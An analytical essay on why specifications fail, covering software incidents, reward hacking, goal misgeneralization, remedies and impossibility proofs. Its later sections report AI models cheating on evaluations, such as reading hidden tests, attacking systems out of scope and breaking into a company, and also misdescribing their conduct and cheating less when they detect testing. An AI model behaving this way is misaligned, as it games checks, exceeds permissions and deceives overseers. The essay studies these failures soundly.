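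The 44% represents 15 incidents in a small collection, and not all control systems run on software, so it is not a rate for all software, although people often cite it as one. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that a systematic approach to risk could have anticipated most of the failures, so its figure supports more careful specification at least as much as it supports the view that specifications must always fall short.

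In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed in order to work, or because the developers had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. In Jackson's terms, the developers had started from the wrong R or S, or from a false W. Testing exposed these errors before launch, so the study also shows that such faults can sometimes be caught in time.

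In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that make several computers work together and whose cores had been mathematically proved correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code linking the core to the network, the disk and the operating system, where the proofs had assumed behaviour that did not always occur. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

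That last result is good evidence that verification removed the kind of error it was meant to remove. With those errors gone, the sample could hardly have contained anything except faults at the edges of what had been proved. None of these studies gives the probability that a new system has a faulty specification. Their percentages cannot be combined, because one sample consists of incidents, another of errors caught in testing and the third of bugs that survived a proof. Still, faults in what engineers specified or assumed made up a large part of each sample.

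### Specifications drafted from plain language

Checking specifications has become more urgent because AI models now write a great deal of code that nobody reads closely. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes using the same models to write down what the code is supposed to do, in a form that a computer can check. He gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or removing both. A model will usually write code that keeps one. If the user wanted both removed, the program will run without errors but give the wrong answer. A single example of input and output would show which meaning the user intended.

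A system called TiCoder looks for such examples. It generates several candidate programs from one request, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. Each answer eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. This is a large effect for very little extra work, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. The AI agents in the previous section often failed to ask questions or asked ones that were too vague. TiCoder addresses this weakness by using disagreements between candidate programs to form specific questions.

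Models can also write general conditions, such as *postconditions*, which are statements that must be true of a program's output. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4 and weaker models, model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Current models may well do better. In a more demanding task, a system called 3DGen turned the prose standards for 20 network data formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool produced provably correct code for reading those formats.

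A drafted specification may be wrong, and as Lahiri says, only the user can finally judge it. Automatic checks can help. One method tests whether the specification accepts examples of correct input and output, then alters the outputs and tests whether it rejects them. This exposed a fault in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share, but it required only that everything in the answer appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. A program that always returned an empty answer would have passed.

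Most of the results Lahiri reports come from his own group and its collaborators, and most concern short, self-contained functions. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend them to large systems whose parts run at the same time and depend on one another, or to the everyday work of changing existing programs.

Better agreement between S and the user's intention would not have been enough at Warsaw. If a tool of this kind had asked an Airbus engineer whether reverse thrust should stay locked when only one shock absorber has compressed, the engineer might reasonably have said yes, picturing an aircraft whose wheel brushes the runway before it climbs away. Those sensor readings fit that aircraft and flight 2904 equally well, so a good answer depends on knowing which situation is likely and which mistake is worse. That knowledge belongs to W, and examples of inputs and outputs do not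 contain it.

### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Engineers can also keep checking W after the system goes into service. In *Requirements Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (1995), Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed adding code to a running system to gather evidence of whether it still met its requirements, so that users and maintainers would learn when it was operating in an environment it was not designed for.

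The run-time checks that Lahiri describes test a program's behaviour against its specification each time it runs. Such a check would have reported nothing wrong at Warsaw, because the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust worked as specified throughout. A monitor for W instead needs a separate source of information about the same fact, and the A320 had some. According to the flight recorder, the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed zero when the right wheels touched, and the nose wheel was on the ground three seconds later. The left shock absorber did not register a landing for another six seconds. A program comparing these readings could have detected that the aircraft was apparently on the ground but did not count as landed.

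Any such monitor also relies on assumptions. The altimeter showed zero even before the nose wheel came down, when the aircraft might still have bounced, and a monitor quick enough to be useful will sometimes raise a false alarm. A monitor can also check only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down. The operators of the Thule radar would have needed one that checked for the moon, and anyone who thought to build it could have included the moon in the specification.

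Designers also have to decide what the system should do when the signal appears. The signal means that meeting S no longer gives any assurance of R, but it does not identify the right action. Unlocking reverse thrust automatically would have helped at Warsaw, but could be disastrous in flight if the altimeter were wrong. A warning might have prompted the pilots to abandon the landing, which the commission thought they should have done even after the right wheels touched down. But with the lock unchanged, a warning could not have helped them brake any sooner.

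## What happens when a machine maximises an incomplete objective

The lock on flight 2904's thrust reversers applied one fixed rule, and the gap in that rule did harm only because the wind, the water and the crew's speed happened to expose it. Similarly, a train door traps a strap thinner than its test piece only if one happens to be in the way. But a machine that maximises a score compares many possible actions and keeps whichever scores highest. Harm then depends much less on bad luck, because if the machine can raise its score by using up something the score leaves out, it will tend to find a way to do so.

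*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true measure. In one example, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In another, universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

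### Ten units of nursing time

Suppose a program divides ten units of nursing time between a hospital's emergency department, which gets x, and its wards, which get y. The hospital values both, and each extra unit in either place helps less than the one before, so let the true value be ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The program's score is x alone, because waiting times in the emergency department are easier to measure than the quality of care on the wards.

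| Emergency (x) | Wards (y) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

At first the program does what the hospital would want, because the emergency department was short of staff. Once the split is even, the score keeps rising but the true value falls. By x = 8 the whole improvement is gone, and as the wards' share approaches zero, the true value falls without limit. A manager who reviewed the program at the even split would have found that everything had improved. Early improvement may therefore show only that the hospital started with too little of what the proxy measures, not that the proxy is sound.

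Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward similarly rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. One group wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and s lists how much of each there is. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits what is possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only some of the L attributes, and the robot increases this proxy as far as the constraint allows.

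If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly to gain a little more of something the proxy includes.

The main theorem shows that, under two conditions, maximising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, often because of diminishing returns. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary, since without it the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

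Small changes to the hospital example show what each condition does. If a rule guaranteed the wards three units, the program would stop at x = 7, where the true value is 3.04, still higher than at the start. If returns did not diminish and the true value was simply x + y, every division would be worth 10, so the program could do no harm.

The theorem is much less worrying in practice if the omitted attributes cannot fall far. Laws, physical limits and other people's objections keep many things from falling below a certain level, and ward staff would presumably protest long before they were down to 0.1 units. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible, and it does not estimate how soon the harm begins.

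Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even balance gives 5 of each and a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. Whichever two attributes the designers include in the system's objective, the total eventually drops below its starting value.

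### Proxies that could never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy is safe to maximise, whatever route the search takes. A *policy* is a rule that fixes how likely a machine is to take each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward a machine can expect from following policy π. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

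J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and its owner values all three equally. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores higher on this proxy than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either counted room.

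This protection disappears if the robot can leave some of its choices to chance. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The attic-only robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner would prefer the other one.

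The same thing happens in every environment the model covers. Over all *stochastic* policies, which may involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so gives no guidance, or if both rank every policy in the same order, so that the proxy has lost nothing that matters. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the machine takes each action in each situation. If neither sum is constant and the two rank policies differently, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. Such a change is always available when probabilities can vary continuously. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because these vary continuously too.

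If the machine chooses from a finite list of policies, however, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies differ enough in what they do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with corrected conditions. The proof does little to help a designer, because it constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designer could not write down.

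The definition of "unhackable" is so strict that a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and no training process would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues concede that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would rank that policy badly. They also observed in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee against reward hacking based on the proxy alone.

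A small error in a proxy can nevertheless do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward M by reaching its final goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state earning little. A state on the way to the goal should earn nothing, because it is useful only as a means. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step spent there, the agent does best by staying in that state forever and never reaches the goal. The designer caused this by adding a small reward, without leaving anything out of the proxy.

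### When training produces a different goal

So far the machine has maximised the objective its designers gave it, but a trained model may not do even that. Bengio and colleagues describe a video game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what its designers wanted. During training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end. The mistake showed only when the two no longer coincided.

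Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this failure from a flawed specification. The specification is correct, but the agent competently pursues a goal that produced good results in training and produces bad ones in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported the first experimental demonstrations, warns that such an agent may be more dangerous than one that simply fails, because it can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

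In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no realistic training process produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. A model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. Its training data are a finite sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best settings.

This shows that trained models are imperfect, which few people would dispute. An image classifier that mislabels some photographs has not acquired a goal of its own, so the loss of control that Maier and colleagues fear needs further argument. The coin experiment is better evidence for a wrong goal because the agent's errors were all in the same direction. The reward was already correct, so rewriting it could not have helped, but training on levels with the coin in different places might have.

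### Models that break the rules of a test

A test score is also a proxy, because testers want to know what a model can do but the score records only which answers pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of this difference. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

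METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Its time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
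| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the highest figure is a poor guide to the model's ability. Sol's detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

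*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the same behaviour in five models. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, under rules that limited what it could attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model read the record of every run and flagged actions that were out of scope or broke the rules. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

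The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models, in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. OpenAI's models went further in July 2026, when they broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

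AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is evidence against the idea that any stronger model will exploit its score more. It is consistent with the theorems, because they compare different amounts of optimisation of the same proxy, while these models came from different training processes.

The tests also do not establish why a model cheats. A model receives no reward during an evaluation, so its behaviour there reflects what it learned earlier. Training may have rewarded cheating, which would be a fault in the proxy, or the model may have learned the wrong lesson from sound rewards, as the coin agent did. In some cases, the model may have misunderstood what was allowed. When AISI asked models about their conduct, they did not consistently admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than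 half the time, and often presented a prohibited action as allowed.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) measures cheating by planting opportunities for it in ten categories of work, including mathematics and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a different set of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. The low figures are good evidence that developers can reduce this behaviour, at least in situations like the ones tested.

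But a cheating rate is only a proxy for honesty. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities its designers planted. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result fits a concern METR raised in June, that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

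Scores also affect what models become good at. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers abilities useful for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that training on rewards has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Judgement resembles the hospital's neglected wards, except that it seems to be improving more slowly than coding, not getting worse.

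### Limits on optimisation and their costs

If maximising a proxy does harm only past a certain point, one remedy is to stop before then. Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI because nobody can locate that point in advance, but this also makes the limit hard to set. In the hospital, the best place to stop is x = 5, but the score doesn't show this. Stopping at x = 3 is safe but gives up some of the benefit, since the true value there is 3.04 instead of 3.22. If the hospital had started with eight units in the emergency department, even one step would have done harm. A manager could find the right point by regularly assessing care on the wards, but the program used a proxy because care there was difficult to assess.

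Skalse and colleagues recommend a version of this remedy for rewards learned from people. Developers would use such a reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validate the policy before release. The decision to deploy would rest on evidence other than the training score, but the validation has to catch whatever the score missed.

Another remedy is to penalise the machine for departing from behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the machine follows the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A penalty that grows with distance from the base policy keeps the machine near situations where the correlation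 held. It also limits improvement, because the machine can only do better than the base policy by departing from it. A car that must drive much as people do will keep some of their bad habits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, on effects instead of behaviour, which requires the robot to hold every unnamed attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy scores the named attributes as the person would. In the hospital, this limit would stop the program from doing anything, since all ten units are in use and any unit given to the emergency department must come from the wards. If the wards had five units and three were idle, the program could safely assign the idle units to the emergency department. In practice, the robot would also have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain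 difficult.

The remaining remedy is to keep revising the objective. In one interactive model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, this doesn't help, because between two inspections the robot could destroy a vast amount of something the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.

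They therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up unnamed things only as far as it must to raise the score. The person can then improve the outcome by naming whatever matters most at the moment. With two units in the emergency department and eight on the wards, a little more time is worth 1/2 per unit in the emergency department and 1/8 on the wards, so the person names the emergency department. If the program overshoots to six and four, the values are 1/6 and 1/4, and the person names the wards. This can keep producing gains until the two values are equal, at five units each.

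This remedy is the most attractive because it never requires a complete objective. But it depends on a person who can tell what currently matters most, including things that were too hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for that person to react, which gives up much of the speed that makes automation useful. Finally, the robot must not obstruct revisions to its objective, and some researchers hope to ensure this by leaving it uncertain about what the objective is.

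Feedback can also teach a model to satisfy the person checking it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, told IT Brew that evading monitors may be the most efficient way for models to obtain their reward. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because such training could pressure the model to conceal its intentions. The developers can still read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they can't use it as feedback.

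## What the impossibility proofs establish

Better proxies and regular revision can narrow the gap between what a machine does and what people want. Some researchers claim to have proved that nothing could ever close it. They often put this as the claim that no algorithm perfectly encodes human instructions. A claim that universal needs a proof, and the proofs people cite concern several different things.

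### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If some program H could solve it, a programmer could write another program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953, proving that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program does with each input, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never opens the doors of a moving train" is a behavioural property. A limit on the length of a program's description is not behavioural, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The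 Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a computer can easily check such limits.

A checker that could decide whether any program is safe, meaning that the program never opens the doors of a moving train, would solve the halting problem. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program N that runs M on w and then, if M finishes, opens the doors of a moving train. N is unsafe if M halts and safe if M runs forever, because in that case N never reaches the instruction to open the doors. We could therefore use the checker's answer for N to determine whether M halts on w, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. To prove the same result for other properties, we only have to change the last step of N.

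*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct version for AI. An imaginary model contains a copy of the checker, runs the copy on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "safe".

The theorem rules out a single procedure that accepts every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. It does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know". Many programming languages have a checker of this kind, which rejects any program it cannot verify, including some harmless ones. Engineers can also restrict the programs they write, or prove something about one program at a time. For example, textbooks contain short proofs that particular programs sort lists correctly, even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

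The theorem also assumes that the property to be verified has already been specified precisely, so it cannot prove that people are unable to write such a specification.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* combines this theorem with Turing's result to conclude, more broadly, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and provably limited in others. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but engineers can still prove that a particular program on it never divides by zero.

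### Programs built together with their proofs

Rice's theorem leaves room for proving individual programs correct, and the best evidence is that people have done it. One example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls access to memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked properly. The proof took about 20 person-years.

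CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, translates C code into processor instructions, and most of it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found wrong translations in every compiler, but the errors they found in CompCert were all in parts the proof didn't cover. Leroy's team avoided the obstacle in Rice's theorem by writing a program they could prove things about.

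Melo and colleagues want developers to start with a small set of models and operations proved compliant, and combine them only in ways that preserve compliance. Developers could still build infinitely many systems this way. One such operation is a filter. A *judge function* J(i, o) returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i; otherwise the system gives a fallback output that J accepts. The filter works whatever the model inside it does, as long as the model and the judge both finish running and every input has an acceptable fallback. A chatbot can meet this last condition by declining to answer, but an aircraft in flight has no harmless default.

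AI agents make this harder because they run a model in a loop. Each output may pass the filter while the loop never ends, and a judge waiting for the final result would have nothing to assess. Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole system to halt. Cutting the loop off after a fixed number of steps guarantees this. They also suggest an objective with a penalty that grows over time. This is weaker because it only makes stopping score better, and a trained model may not pursue the objective it was given.

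Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting also makes it possible to decide other properties, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and opens the doors of a moving train if M has finished by then. It stops on every input, but it is safe for all n only if M never halts, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as the halting problem. If every input is L bits long, a computer can in principle check all 2^L of them. They accept that this quickly becomes impractical, so they prefer the filter.

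Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite machines can be checked only case by case. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. An AI that rewrites itself might become any of many finite machines, and no general procedure can certify them all in advance. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its safety certificate.

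The conclusion is too strong. Developers could replace the model behind the filter every day, and the outputs would still satisfy J as long as the model could not alter the filter. A system could also accept only those changes to itself that had been proved safe. It would miss some safe improvements that nobody could prove safe, which Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts as a loss of generality, but it could still change.

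However, any mistake in J carries over to a proof about J. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty, and they assume for their argument that somebody has already defined it.

### Counting situations

Another argument does concern whether people can write the specification. Suppose the right action depends on yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is obstructed. Each added feature doubles the number of possible situations, and a complete rule has to classify each one as allowed or forbidden. If the classifications follow no pattern, the rule can only be a list with one bit for each situation.

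| Yes-or-no features | Situations | Size of a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes |
| 40 | About 1.1 × 10^12 | 137 gigabytes |
| 300 | About 2 × 10^90 | More bits than there are atoms in the observable universe |

Almost no possible rule has a description much shorter than the full list of its answers, one for each situation. If there are N situations, there are 2^N possible yes-or-no rules, but far fewer short descriptions. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list, which for 20 yes-or-no features is about a million bits long.

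A rule with a pattern can be short however many situations it covers. "Keep the train still if any of the 300 sensors detects an obstruction" specifies what to do in all 2 × 10^90 cases. The argument shows that most conceivable rules have no short specification, but people do not choose what they want at random from all conceivable rules. Their verdicts come from brains with perhaps 10^15 connections. If those connections determine what a person would say, some description of that person's verdicts is far shorter than 10^90 bits. Nobody could write or read that description, and it would include the person's mistakes.

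How long a specification must be therefore depends on how much pattern there is in what people want, and nobody has measured that. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. It lists content recommendation, drafting emails and translation as extremely hard to specify. Its evidence is that attempts at specification tend to be long. The EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages, yet it isn't formal and its critics say it is incomplete.

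That is reasonable evidence that such specifications are hard to write, but a long document does not show that no shorter one would do. It may be impossible to prove this. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any given set of axioms, there is a length beyond which they cannot prove that any particular object has no shorter description. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also define a formal specification as a program that decides whether any other program does the task, and Rice's theorem rules out such a program even for sorting. Their conjecture makes more sense if the specification judges individual outputs, as J does.

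Even if the conjecture is true, a million-line specification is possible. The Linux kernel is many times longer, and a large trained model stores even more information. But nobody could read a specification of that size and confirm that it matched what they wanted.

### Tasks that no simple reward can express

Some limits come from how developers specify a machine's task. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to collect as much as it can. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step (the situation, the action and what happened next). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain simple tasks.

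Their example has two situations with two possible actions in each, like a security robot that passes a front door and a back door on every round and can check or skip each one. The robot must check at least one door, and its owner is equally happy if it checks the front, the back or both. All three should therefore earn the same total reward, and checking neither should earn less.

If checking both doors earns the same as checking only the front and the same as checking only the back, then neither check adds anything, so checking neither door must earn as much as the other three options.

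The owner could get round this by rewarding each check. That would put all three acceptable routines above the bad one, as Abel and colleagues point out, though the robot would then always check both doors. Alternatively, if the robot's record of its situation included whether it had checked the front door, the reward could penalise it for skipping the back door only when it had skipped the front. The same kind of memory would help with the task "always go in the same direction", an example in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Any Markov reward that makes "always left" and "always right" equally good also makes switching between them equally good.

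Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly when a suitable reward exists. If a person's preferences meet four standard conditions, there is a reward that fits them, though it may depend on the whole history. A fifth condition makes a Markov reward possible. It concerns how much the strength of a preference between two possible futures changes when the same step is added before both. Human goals may not meet even the first four conditions. One requires that a person can compare any two outcomes, if only to be indifferent between them, and Bowling and colleagues cite philosophical work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all.

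The robot's task can still be specified exactly in one short sentence: check at least one door on every round. Abel and colleagues found a limit on rewards, which are one way of giving a machine a task. They also supplied an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists.

### Instructions from several people

When several people give an instruction together, there may be no single intention to encode. Suppose three residents are deciding whether to keep Fuller's truck in the park, send it to a museum, or scrap it. Ann ranks keeping it first, the museum second, and scrapping it third. Bob ranks the museum first, scrapping it second, and keeping it third. Cara ranks scrapping it first, keeping it second, and the museum third. Two of the three prefer keeping it to the museum, two prefer the museum to scrapping it, and two prefer scrapping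 it to keeping it. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would have preferred a different one.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He proved that no method of turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking can meet three conditions at once. The group must prefer one option to another whenever every member does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member's preferences may always prevail.

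A developer who promises an AI that follows "what people want" therefore has to say how to combine their wishes, and any method based on rankings alone will break one of Arrow's conditions. But the theorem does not rule out clear instructions from a group. It applies only when there are at least three options. Even then, majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking if the options lie on a line, as speed limits do, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Arrow's proof also covers only methods based on rankings, so it does not apply to methods that compare how strongly different people feel.

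The theorem also does not apply to instructions from one person. It assumes that each member's ranking is complete and known, so it concerns disagreement among members, not vague wording. The voting methods are easy to specify exactly.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose that where people cannot agree on a specification, they could specify how to choose one, as constitutions do for laws. Their example is WeBuildAI, a system for allocating donated food that gives voting power to donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs it. The approach only works if people accept the procedure even when they lose, and they may disagree about the procedure too.

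### The theorems of *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much more sweeping claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The central argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules a system should follow, but they would need that list to choose training examples that fully cover the rules. This overlooks that people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind it. An editor can mark a thousand clumsy sentences without a complete theory of style. A model trained on those judgements may still misjudge a sentence nobody marked, but this risk does not show that perfect safety is logically impossible.

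Yao also offers a series of theorems, one of which is that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and is still catastrophically unsafe. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on every tested input and disastrously on one that nobody tested. The proof is correct, and people have built such systems. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

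The theorem gives much less reason to worry about a system that nobody designed around its tests, because it doesn't show how likely such a system is to fail. Random testing can put a limit on that likelihood. If a system passes n tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so a thousand passes support a rate below 0.3%. Yao argues that high-impact systems need a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion tests to establish. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

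Trained models fall between these cases. Developers adjust a model until it does well on their tests, so it is partly built to pass them even if nobody intends to cheat. Keeping some tests out of development reduces this problem, but it helps less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to do.

Another theorem is that verifying perfect safety is *coNP-complete*, which means no known method is fast in every case. The proof builds an arbitrary logical formula into a system's behaviour, so checking the system is as hard as checking the formula. The general problem of verifying circuits is just as hard, but chip designers regularly do it because the circuits they design are not the worst cases.

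Yao extends this result to systems with a small permitted error rate, but the proof covers only rates below 1/2^m, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. That is less than one error across all possible situations. A rate of one in a billion is below this limit only if the system has 29 inputs or fewer. With 29 inputs there are about 537 million situations, which a computer could check one by one. Yao claims that no sufficiently complex system can meet the one-in-a-billion standard, but the limit shrinks as inputs are added, so the proof does not cover that standard for systems with 30 or more inputs.

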